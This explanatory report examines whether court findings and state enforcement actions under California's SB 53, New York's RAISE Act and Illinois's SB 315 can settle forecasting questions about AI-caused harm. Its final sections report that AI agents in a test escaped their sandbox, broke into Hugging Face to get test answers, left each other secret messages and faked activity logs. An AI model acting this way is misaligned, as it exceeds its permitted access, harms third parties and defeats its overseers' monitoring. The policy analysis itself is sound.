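# Enforcement actions, lawsuits and court findings as evidence that an AI harm occurred

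## How forecasting questions are settled and why courts seem suited to the task

A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules for deciding the answer by a set date. One example is "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" from Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post probabilities for future events and are scored for accuracy. (The answer was No.) On a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a contract's price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. US exchanges listed only about five such contracts a year between 2006 and 2020 but certified about 1,600 in 2025, according to *Prediction Markets* (2026), a notice from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees these markets.

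People who forecast AI catastrophes use the same tools, but no statistics office publishes a monthly count of disasters caused by AI. After a blackout, an epidemic or a market crash, somebody has to decide whether the damage was large enough to count and whether an AI system caused it. Courts regularly decide questions of that kind, so a forecaster might reasonably want to rely on their findings.

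### Who decides the answer

To resolve a forecasting question is to declare it answered, and platforms do this quite differently. At Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question. Besides Yes and No, they can choose Ambiguous, when nobody can establish what happened, or Annulled, when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. Either choice voids the question, so nobody gets a score. Metaculus' *Rules for Competitions* leave the final decision to the company's "sole discretion".

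According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday* on Astral Codex Ten, the US exchange Kalshi has a staff member judge whether events satisfy the rules. Its rival Polymarket relies on a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters on the losing side forfeit their stake to the winners, so each voter tries to choose the answer that most others will choose. The true answer is usually the easiest guess. On Manifold, a site known for play-money markets, the person who wrote the question often decides the outcome.

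Whoever settles a forecasting question is supposed to follow its text. Metaculus compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract, because forecasters who read them differently are in effect answering different questions. Reasonable people still read them differently. Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, and the voters who settled the market switched sides several times over whether his jacket counted before deciding on No. Some of these disputes go to court. The *Golan v Kalshi complaint* (2026), filed in March, is a proposed class action over how Kalshi settled a market on whether Ali Khamenei would leave office as Iran's Supreme Leader. Like any complaint, it contains only one side's allegations. That same month, the CFTC asked the public what rules exchanges should have for disputes about whether an event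 has occurred.

### What a resolution source needs

To avoid such disputes, question writers name a resolution source, which is the document, body or event that determines the answer. Polymarket's *Resolution Sources* distinguishes between markets that use a single source, such as the Federal Register, markets that accept any of several sources, and markets that rely on a "consensus of credible reporting".

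A good source has authority, meaning that people who lose because of its answer will mostly accept that answer. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend data that a reliable publisher releases regularly, with a fallback in case the releases stop.

It also has to give a clear answer. The same guidelines use a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant who could see the future could say definitively if the criteria came true. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about cultured meat that would have failed this test. By late 2021 it was unclear what it meant for a restaurant to "regularly" sell the product, or even what a restaurant was, and the two sides needed an arbiter. As a remedy, FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* recommends naming the document or announcement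 that would prove the event.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, list timeliness among the main qualities of a good question. They used AI agents to write and resolve 1,499 questions, and noticed that when a question asked whether a large institution would follow through on an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always No. Large institutions, including courts, are slow.

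The last requirement, a close match between what the source reports and what the forecaster wants to know, is the easiest to overlook. Kalshi once ran a market on how many people watched the Oscars, to be settled by the figure in a major news source. The New York Times published a number within minutes of the ceremony and a higher, correct one the next day. Kalshi used the first number, so the market paid out on a wrong figure even though its source was authoritative, clear and fast.

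### A harm, and a ruling about a harm

Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has moderators check whether a question is about the named source or about the "true answer". "When will the WHO announce that the COVID-19 pandemic has ended?" is about the source, because the announcement is the event being forecast. "Will 2021 be the hottest year on record according to NASA?" is about the climate, and NASA is named as a reliable source of temperature data. Unless the question's author stresses otherwise, Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer.

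For AI catastrophes the same distinction separates "a critical harm occurred" from "a legal body said so by the deadline". Critical harm is a term from two legislative texts, California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act, for mass casualties or very large damage caused by an AI model. Here is a sample question that uses it:

> Within five years, will an AI model cause a critical harm?
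>
> This question resolves Yes if, within five years of its opening, a court finds that an AI model caused a critical harm. Otherwise it resolves No.

The headline is about the world and the rules are about courts. Two kinds of error can slip in between.

A false negative occurs when an AI causes harm but no court confirms it in time. This can happen because nobody sues, the parties settle, or the case is still pending when the five years run out. Metaculus warns that a high burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve No, though it tolerates this in some cases if there is a clear way to reach either answer. The sample question meets that condition because it resolves No if no court has confirmed a harm by the last day. But it would resolve No whether nothing had happened or thousands of people had died and the trial was set for the following spring.

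A false positive is a legal outcome that counts as Yes although no such harm occurred. This can happen because a jury gets the facts wrong, but the more common cause is probably loosely written question rules. Manifold's *Will an AI provider be sued* covered suits over an AI system's actions, and a case with some merit could count without any finding of liability. One commenter argued that a Georgia suit over false statements by ChatGPT fitted the rules for Yes, even though it had ended in summary judgment for OpenAI. That may be a fair reading of a question about being sued, but anyone who took a Yes on that basis as evidence that an AI system had done legally recognised damage would be concluding the opposite of what the court decided.

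Sources can also be wrong or corrupted. Another Polymarket contract depended on whether maps by the Institute for the Study of War would show that Russia had captured the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Hours before the deadline, the map falsely showed the town as captured. The market resolved Yes, and the institute then disowned the update and fired a staff member. Courts are appealing in large part because it is much harder to get a false verdict past two sets of lawyers than to alter a map.

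### The case for courts

Existing forecasting questions about AI disasters use different criteria, so the same event could easily resolve Yes on one and No on another. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a LessWrong post, compares several of them. One Manifold question counts only direct damage and values each death at $10 million. Two Metaculus questions require the AI to behave unexpectedly and exclude disasters caused by human negligence. Another Manifold question counts damage that someone deliberately uses AI to cause. A reader asked whether the tech sector's loss of roughly $1 trillion when the Chinese lab DeepSeek went viral would count as a loss caused by AI, and the rules of two of the questions didn't explicitly exclude it.

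The hard part of settling these questions is establishing causation, which is usually left to somebody's judgment. A Manifold market on which AI company will be responsible for the deaths of 5,000 Americans lets the market's creator decide who is responsible. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, based on a question by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, requires the AI system to be the primary cause, and suggests thinking of this as who is "legally (or morally) at fault". Courts seem suited to such questions because they already decide who is legally at fault.

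Courts test evidence by letting each side challenge the other's. According to the U.S. federal judiciary's guide *Civil Cases*, the judge can exclude testimony that is irrelevant, unfairly prejudicial or outside the witness's own knowledge. An AI developer facing a claim over mass deaths would have strong reason to hire the best experts available and contest each step in the causal argument. A finding that survives these challenges deserves more weight than a consensus of news reports, which may all rely on one source.

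Courts can also compel people to hand over evidence that a forecasting platform has no power to demand. The logs and internal test results that would show what a model did are likely to be held by its developer. In discovery, each side in a lawsuit can require the other to produce documents and emails, and to answer questions under oath, according to the National Women's Law Center's *Civil Litigation Process*. Outsiders don't automatically see any of this material. Journalists have no right to attend depositions, the sessions of sworn questioning before trial, and what the parties exchange in discovery is not part of the trial record, according to U.S. Courts. Forecasters therefore benefit mostly if the case gets as far as a ruling or a trial.

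Courts put a fair amount on record compared with other sources used to settle forecasting questions. Nearly all filings in federal civil cases are available online through a system called PACER. A federal judge who tries a case without a jury must state the facts they found and the legal conclusions they drew from them, while juries explain much less about their decisions.

Judges are also independent of the forecasters. A federal judge has no stake in a prediction market and will not be pressured by its traders. In March 2025, by contrast, holders of Yes contracts on a US-Ukraine mineral deal waited until Polymarket's employees were out of the office, then flooded the voting system with calls to resolve the market as Yes. They won, although no full agreement existed.

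Finally, courts would investigate the event so that the people resolving the question don't have to. Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and when Bosse and colleagues had an expert resolve 100 questions by hand, each took 13 minutes on average. An administrator could read the last page of a judgment in that time, but couldn't investigate a mass-casualty event.

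Metaculus' checklist raises a serious objection to using courts, because it discourages questions that depend on an official body saying particular words. Its example of a poor question is whether any part of the US government would conclude that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Hubei. Officials under pressure choose vague words, and forecasters then argue over them. The checklist makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms, and a judgment seems to fall under it, since a judge with a live claim to decide can't issue a carefully hedged statement instead of a ruling. But the judge will decide only the claim brought, in that claim's legal terms, which may not include "critical harm". Of the four requirements, courts therefore look weakest in theory on the close match.

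Forecasters already use courts as resolution sources, though mostly for an easier task. Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2025) was about awards of at least $100 million over the use of data to train a large AI model; 104 forecasters put the chance at 15.5%. Court cases and investigations made up 150 of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated. Such questions are typically about what the legal system will do, so the ruling is the event being forecast, as the WHO announcement was. The sample question is of the NASA kind because it uses the court to measure something else.

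### What each stage of a civil case decides

A damages suit over an AI disaster would be a civil case, and so would most enforcement actions (cases that a public authority, such as a state attorney general, brings over a breach of the law). The table follows the order of a federal case. State courts differ in detail.

| Stage | What happens | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Lawyers or officials gather facts | Whether to sue |
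| Complaint | The plaintiff files an account of the injury and how the defendant caused it | Nothing yet; these are allegations |
| Motion to dismiss | The defendant argues, for example, that the court lacks jurisdiction or that the law recognises no such claim | Whether the case can go forward |
| Discovery | The sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath | What evidence each side will have |
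| Summary judgment | A party argues that no factual dispute needs a trial and that the law favours its side | Whether the judge can rule on all or part of the case without a trial |
| Trial | Both sides present evidence and arguments in open court | What the jury or judge gets to hear |
| Verdict | The jury decides, or the judge if there is no jury | Whether the defendant is responsible for the harm, and usually how much to pay |
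| Judgment | The court enters the result on its docket | Who has won, and what relief they get |
| Appeal | A dissatisfied party asks a higher court to review the case | Whether the judgment stands |

The plaintiff has to prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Procedures* explains as "more likely than not". This is a far lower standard than the one in criminal cases, proof beyond reasonable doubt.

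The early stages of a lawsuit can mislead forecasters. A judge who refuses to dismiss a lawsuit has not found that anything in it is true, even if headlines suggest otherwise. Here, a finding means a statement of fact that a judge or jury makes in deciding a case, and it usually appears in a summary judgment ruling, a verdict or a judge's written decision after trial. Most lawsuits end without one. U.S. Courts reports that the "overwhelming majority" of civil cases end before trial, many of them in settlements whose terms the public may never see.

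The sample question doesn't say whether a finding counts while an appeal is pending, which the rules of a court-based market have to specify. Under the rules of Accrue's *Will Elon Musk win his case against Sam Altman*, only the trial-level outcome counts, regardless of appeals, and procedural victories without substantive relief on the merits are excluded. Counting the trial verdict gives an earlier answer, but a higher court may overturn it. Waiting for the appeal removes some false positives but adds false negatives if the deadline is fixed.

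## What the frontier AI laws let a court decide

A court's possible findings after an AI disaster depend on which claims the law allows. Three US states have passed laws about catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models, and these are the natural first place for a forecaster to look for a legal test of catastrophe.

California's law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved in September 2025. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026),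 replaced the act's original text with one that closely follows California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which phases in its duties between January 2027 and January 2028.

All three laws use the same thresholds to define a catastrophic risk: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The penalties are for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow a safety plan. A court can impose them when nobody has been hurt, so a penalty does not mean that a court has found a disaster of that size.

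### The duties and who can enforce them

The laws cover "frontier models", general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also report critical safety incidents, which the laws define narrowly, and send state officials regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework. A false statement isn't a violation if the developer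 made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

The enforcement clauses are nearly the same in all three states:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a penalty | Not publishing or sending a required document; a false or misleading statement; not reporting an incident; not following one's own framework | The same | The same, and not having a yearly independent audit |
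| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Who may sue for the penalty | The Attorney General only | The Attorney General | The Attorney General only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

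The New York and Illinois laws both state that they give private parties no right to sue. People injured in an AI disaster could still sue under ordinary injury law, which all three laws leave in place, but they couldn't sue for a breach of the frontier AI law itself. If the Attorney General decides not to sue, no court will rule on whether the developer owes a penalty.

The penalty clauses also leave out smaller companies. SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. If a company with $400 million in revenue concealed a mass-casualty event, it would be breaking the law, but the Attorney General could not recover this penalty from it. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this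 may require more legislation.

State agencies can impose some penalties under these laws without first going to court. Large developers in New York and Illinois must file a disclosure statement listing their owners and contact people. If a developer fails to file or gives false information, the responsible state agency can hold a hearing and fine it $1,000 a day. A forecasting question that resolves Yes if "an AI developer is penalised under the RAISE Act" could therefore resolve Yes because a developer failed to file this statement.

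California also lets employees sue over retaliation. The law protects staff responsible for managing critical safety incidents if they disclose information that gives them reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. An employee who wins has proved that they had reasonable cause for concern, but the court doesn't need to decide whether the danger was real.

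### Violations without harm, and harm without violations

In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an accusation that shows how a company can break the law without causing any injury. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required models with high cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards designed to stop them from going rogue. The group argued that the model had reached that risk level and that OpenAI seemed to have released it without the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous".

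If the Attorney General took up a case like this and won, the court would have found that a company didn't do what it had promised in its own document. The Attorney General wouldn't have to show that the model hurt anyone, or even that it was likely to.

Each company writes its own framework, so the same conduct can be a violation at one company and lawful at another. A developer that makes more commitments also has more ways to violate them. The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous AI models are, even setting aside whether anyone was harmed.

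Conversely, a catastrophe can happen without any violation of these laws. Suppose a developer publishes a good framework, follows it carefully and tells the truth about it, but somebody uses its model to make a pathogen that kills 200 people. If the developer reports this to the state the next morning, it has done everything these laws require, so the Attorney General has no penalty to sue for.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the intrusion. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report it under any of the three states' definitions.

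AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A state that wants early information has good reason to penalize companies for failing to report or making false statements, whether or not anyone has been hurt yet. But for a forecaster, this means that the penalties mostly measure how honest and orderly companies are.

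The size of a penalty is also weak evidence of how much harm occurred. California caps the penalty at $1 million, a thousandth of the smallest property loss that the law treats as catastrophic, so a company could pay the same maximum for hiding one injury as for hiding a thousand deaths. All three laws tie the amount to the severity of the violation but don't define severity. A judge could reasonably consider the consequences when setting the amount, and might describe them in the ruling, but could also choose the maximum because a company had misled the state for a long time. A forecaster would therefore need to read the judge's reasons.

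### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Harm does matter in one part of these laws, the definition of the incidents that developers must report. All three use the same definition, which covers four kinds of event:

- Weight theft: somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
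- Catastrophe: harm results from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. Behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke doesn't count.

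Weight theft, catastrophe and loss of control all require actual harm, as Arnold and Llerena point out, but deception does not. A court that found an incident of deception would have found that a model became more dangerous, not that anyone was hurt. That finding would still be important to anyone forecasting loss of control.

Even this finding would be hard to get. Deception is difficult to define, especially if the definition depends on what an AI agent intended. Arnold and Llerena think the increase in catastrophic risk is probably the hardest part to prove, since almost any improvement in a model's abilities arguably raises the risk a little.

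The amount of harm required for a critical safety incident also varies. For weight theft and loss of control, one injury is enough. If a frontier model controlling a laboratory robot escaped its developer's control and the robot broke a technician's arm, that would be a critical safety incident. If a model escaped control and destroyed $900 million worth of data without injuring anyone, it would probably not be one, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that meets the definition. So a court's finding that a critical safety incident occurred may not mean that the harm was large.

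SB 53 contains two definitions of "critical safety incident." The one above determines what developers must report. The other, in the whistleblower protections, also includes weight theft that only damages property, and it doesn't require the model to be above the 10^26 threshold. A question that refers to "a critical safety incident as defined in SB 53" is therefore ambiguous about which events count.

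The definitions may also change before a long-running question closes. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. New York's regulator can consider additional reporting requirements. In August 2026, OpenAI called for California's law to go further, a year after lobbying against the bill, according to Fortune (2026).

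### What counts as a catastrophe

Of the four kinds of incident, only catastrophe comes close to what forecasters mean by a critical harm. Its definition is narrower than the headline numbers suggest, because the deaths or damage must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
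- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Many plausible disasters fall outside the list. For example, an AI system running a regional power grid could make a mistake that cuts power to hospitals and kills 80 patients. The system would have committed no cyberattack and stayed under its operator's control, and carelessness alone isn't murder or assault. If a medical chatbot's bad advice killed 500 people over three years, those deaths would also fall outside the list, and they probably wouldn't arise from a single incident either.

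The laws also explicitly exclude lawful activity of the federal government, which could include a military operation. They exclude harm from information that a model provided if it was already publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute.

The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk, and the reportable event is harm from such a risk materialising. A developer could therefore argue that a disaster nobody could have foreseen was not the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. Judges may well reject this argument if the disaster killed 5,000 people. But the most surprising AI disasters are among those that forecasters worry about most, so it would be better if the answer to a forecasting question did not depend on how a judge treated the argument.

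The laws also don't make clear whether the harm itself must pass the threshold. Suppose an AI-run attack on a water system could easily have killed thousands but killed only 12 because an engineer noticed it early. On one reading, a risk of more than 50 deaths materialised and the 12 deaths are harm resulting from it. On the other, the catastrophe the law describes never happened. Arnold and Llerena seem to assume the second, stricter reading, which is probably the more natural one, but the laws don't define "materialization". A forecaster should look for the number of deaths in the ruling rather than infer it from the label.

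All three laws are clear that a loss in the value of equity is not damage to property or loss of property. A fall in share prices, such as the tech sector's losses over DeepSeek, therefore can't make an event catastrophic, however large it is.

Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data and stolen cryptocurrency would presumably count. It is less clear whether lost business would. If a cyberattack by an AI agent closed several ports for a week, it might destroy $200 million worth of equipment and data and cost importers $3 billion in sales. Most people would call this a disaster costing over $3 billion. Whether it meets the legal threshold depends on whether the lost sales are a "loss of property", which the laws leave for a court to decide.

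### Whether a failure-to-report case would force a finding

These laws mention actual harm mainly in the definition of an incident, so the most direct way to get a finding of harm is a case about an incident that a developer didn't report. A developer can break the reporting duty only if an incident occurred. If the Attorney General alleges a catastrophe and the developer denies that one happened, the court must decide whether it did.

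California's law is the best suited to producing a court finding that an AI incident occurred, because it gives the developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident to report it. A developer can only discover an incident that took place, so the state would have to prove that it did to show that the developer missed the deadline.

The logic is weaker in New York and Illinois, where the 72 hours can start when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company might have strong evidence that its model killed someone and not report it, and investigators might establish months later that the death had another cause. The Attorney General could argue that the company still broke the law because it had the evidence and didn't report it. The company could answer that the duty is to report "any critical safety incident", that the belief only starts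 the 72 hours, and that no incident occurred. If a court accepts the state's reading, it can penalise the company without deciding whether any harm occurred.

A more practical problem is that developers have little reason to hide the biggest disasters. An incident report requires little more than a date, a short description and an explanation of why the event qualifies. When an event is already widely known, a company that knows its model was involved would gain almost nothing by withholding that fact and would risk a penalty. If the company reports on time, there is no failure to report, so a court cannot reach a finding this way. Companies are more likely to be tempted to conceal small incidents, such as a single injury during internal testing.

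The most useful case for forecasters would involve a public disaster in which the AI's role is disputed. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a hospital network and 70 patients die. Investigators suspect an AI agent, but the developer denies that its model was involved and files no report. The Attorney General sues. To decide whether the developer failed to report a catastrophe, the court would have to consider whether the model carried out the attack and whether the attack led to the deaths, and a forecasting question needs answers to both.

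Even then, the judge could avoid deciding who attacked the hospitals. A California developer that honestly but mistakenly believed its model had not carried out the attack could argue that it never discovered an incident, and a court that agreed could rule in its favour on that ground. New York's amended act preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the alleged harm. This would encourage the parties to dispute causation, but a court need not settle that question if it can decide the case on other grounds.

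A sensible Attorney General would also choose the allegation that is easiest to prove. If a model escaped its developer's control and 70 people died, the state could plead loss of control and prove only one death. It wouldn't have to show that more than 50 people died or that the risk was foreseeable. The maximum penalty would be the same, but the judgment would be weaker evidence of the disaster's size.

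Developers may eventually be able to avoid the state definitions. The laws let a company meet its reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois process, which also covers risk mitigation and audits. If a company used this option, a court would decide whether it had met the federal standard, which might define an incident differently.

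A court could also examine a harm when deciding claims other than failure to report. A framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the Attorney General alleged that a company had ignored its own plan for responding to one, the court would first have to find that an incident had occurred. A company that publicly denied that its model had contributed to a catastrophe might also be sued under the ban on false statements. The court would then have to examine whether the denial was true, though it could rule for the company without deciding that if the denial was reasonable and made in good faith. These claims seem less likely than failure-to-report claims to produce a finding of harm, since most broken promises and false statements will be about something else.

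The incident reports won't help forecasters much in the meantime, because all three states exempt them from public records laws. Officials must instead publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the incidents they have reviewed, starting by January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. These yearly reports could well arrive before any judgment. But a count of three incidents might mean only that three technicians were injured, and officials may not reveal details that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

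### How the earlier bills treated critical harm

None of the three current laws uses the phrase "critical harm" in its definitions or penalty clauses, so a judge applying them would have no reason to answer the sample question as worded. The two earlier texts that used the phrase set different thresholds and linked harm to penalties in different ways.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have set the threshold at mass casualties, with no number specified, or at least $500 million in damage. The harm would have had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity would also have counted.

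SB 1047 partly tied its main penalty to harm. The Attorney General could have sought it for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, but also for one that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety, so a court could have imposed it before any harm occurred. Even a penalty based on harm wouldn't have shown that a critical harm had occurred, because any harm of these kinds, such as a single injury, would have been enough.

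The bill used the term "critical harm" mainly in its safety duties. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. A judge applying these duties would have assessed the risk of such harm. But the bill would have given courts a better chance of establishing what a model had done, because it required developers to take reasonable care that critical harms could be reliably attributed to the models responsible. It would also have allowed the Attorney General to seek damages, which usually require proof of a loss.

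The penalties were potentially much larger. A first violation carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30%. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million.

The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. It had no clause excluding lost share value. To count harm that another person directly inflicted, a court would have had to find that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, that the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and that the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

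But the original act let the Attorney General seek up to $10 million for a first violation of its duties and $30 million for later ones, even if no such harm had occurred. The amendments cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The amendments also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. The original version covered known critical harms, as well as events such as the theft of model weights if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the current version, developers must report weight theft only if it results in death or injury. Although New York removed the term "critical harm", whether a developer has failed to report an incident now depends more on whether harm actually occurred.

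### What each outcome would establish

When an AI company loses a case under one of these laws, a forecaster needs to know which duty the company broke and, if it failed to report an incident, what kind of incident it was.

| Court outcome | What it would establish about harm |
|---|---|
| Penalty for a missing document or, in Illinois, a missed audit | Nothing |
| Penalty for not following one's own framework | Usually nothing; an incident occurred if the broken promise was about responding to a particular one |
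| Penalty for a false or misleading statement | Usually nothing; possibly that a harm occurred, if the company had falsely denied it |
| Penalty for not reporting weight theft or loss of control | At least one death or injury in which a frontier model was involved, but not the scale |
| Penalty for not reporting a catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk, probably above 50 people or $1 billion, though the ruling needs checking for the actual figures |
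| Penalty for not reporting deception | No harm, but a material increase in catastrophic risk |
| Penalty in New York or Illinois based only on a reasonable belief | The company had good evidence of an incident, which may not have occurred |
| Employee wins a retaliation case | The employee had reasonable cause to believe there was a danger or a violation |
| Developer wins | The state didn't prove a violation; a catastrophe may still have occurred |
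| Case ends without a ruling on the facts | Nothing either way |

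## Attorney-general and regulator actions against AI companies

California does not appear to have collected any penalties under SB 53 since the law took effect in January 2026. In November, though, its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two older, more general laws because the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) had broken into other organisations' computers without being told to. Other states have also sued OpenAI, and a jury has ruled for New Mexico in a similar case against Meta.

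### The Hugging Face intrusion

The incident began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking other computers, so that it could measure their skill accurately. The models ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have had no route to the open internet, but they got out. OpenAI says they reasoned that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and they broke in to get them.

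About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to an OpenAI test. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, but nobody seems to have been hurt.

Hugging Face and OpenAI agree on the main facts of the attack. Hugging Face described it publicly on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible, so no court was needed to establish causation.

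OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the incident. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the groups agreed to cover only 18 days and not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated the incident. A lawsuit can examine those subjects, which bear on fault, without the company's consent.

### Why the state thought SB 53 didn't apply

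Under SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

Snow was probably right. Without a death or an injury, the intrusion couldn't count as weight theft or loss of control, and nothing suggests it came close to a catastrophe. That leaves deception, the one kind of incident that requires no harm. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds a lot like deceiving the developer to avoid its monitoring. But the law excludes behaviour that an evaluation is designed to provoke, and KQED takes this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. A judge might disagree, since OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to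 leave the sandbox or break into another company. Even then, the state would have to prove a material increase in catastrophic risk.

Snow's statement wouldn't bind a judge, but OpenAI's lawyers would surely quote it if Bonta ever accused the company of failing to report the intrusion.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks. California still needs to ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. Its reporting duties may have, but the intrusion would hardly have met the bill's definition of a critical harm.

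### The complaint in California v. OpenAI

State attorneys general were already asking questions by the time of the hearing. On August 4, a coalition of 15 states accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated, in a letter on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026). On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued less than seven weeks later.

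Official announcements at this stage are not a reliable record of what happened. For example, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as "releasing" an experimental model in July, but the agents had escaped from an internal test.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims against OpenAI. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that the models had already escaped. The second claim is for public nuisance, which is conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. He argues that the company's unsafe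 testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the main example, the state alleges attacks on code databases, public information websites and a foreign government's health data. It also alleges an intrusion at OpenAI itself, in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems, and says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

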